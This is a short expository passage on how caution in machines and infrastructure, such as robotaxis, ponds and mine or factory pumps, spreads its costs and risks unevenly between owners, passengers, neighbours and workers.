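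Caution also burdens different people in each case. A robotaxi that hesitates delays its passengers, the drivers behind it and sometimes an ambulance crew. Keeping a pond nearly empty protects its neighbours from flooding but sends more sediment into the stream. In a mine or a factory, caution leaves the owner with higher electricity bills, worn pumps or slower work. The owner therefore gains from loosening the limits, while the people working near the machine or below the reservoir bear most of the risk.
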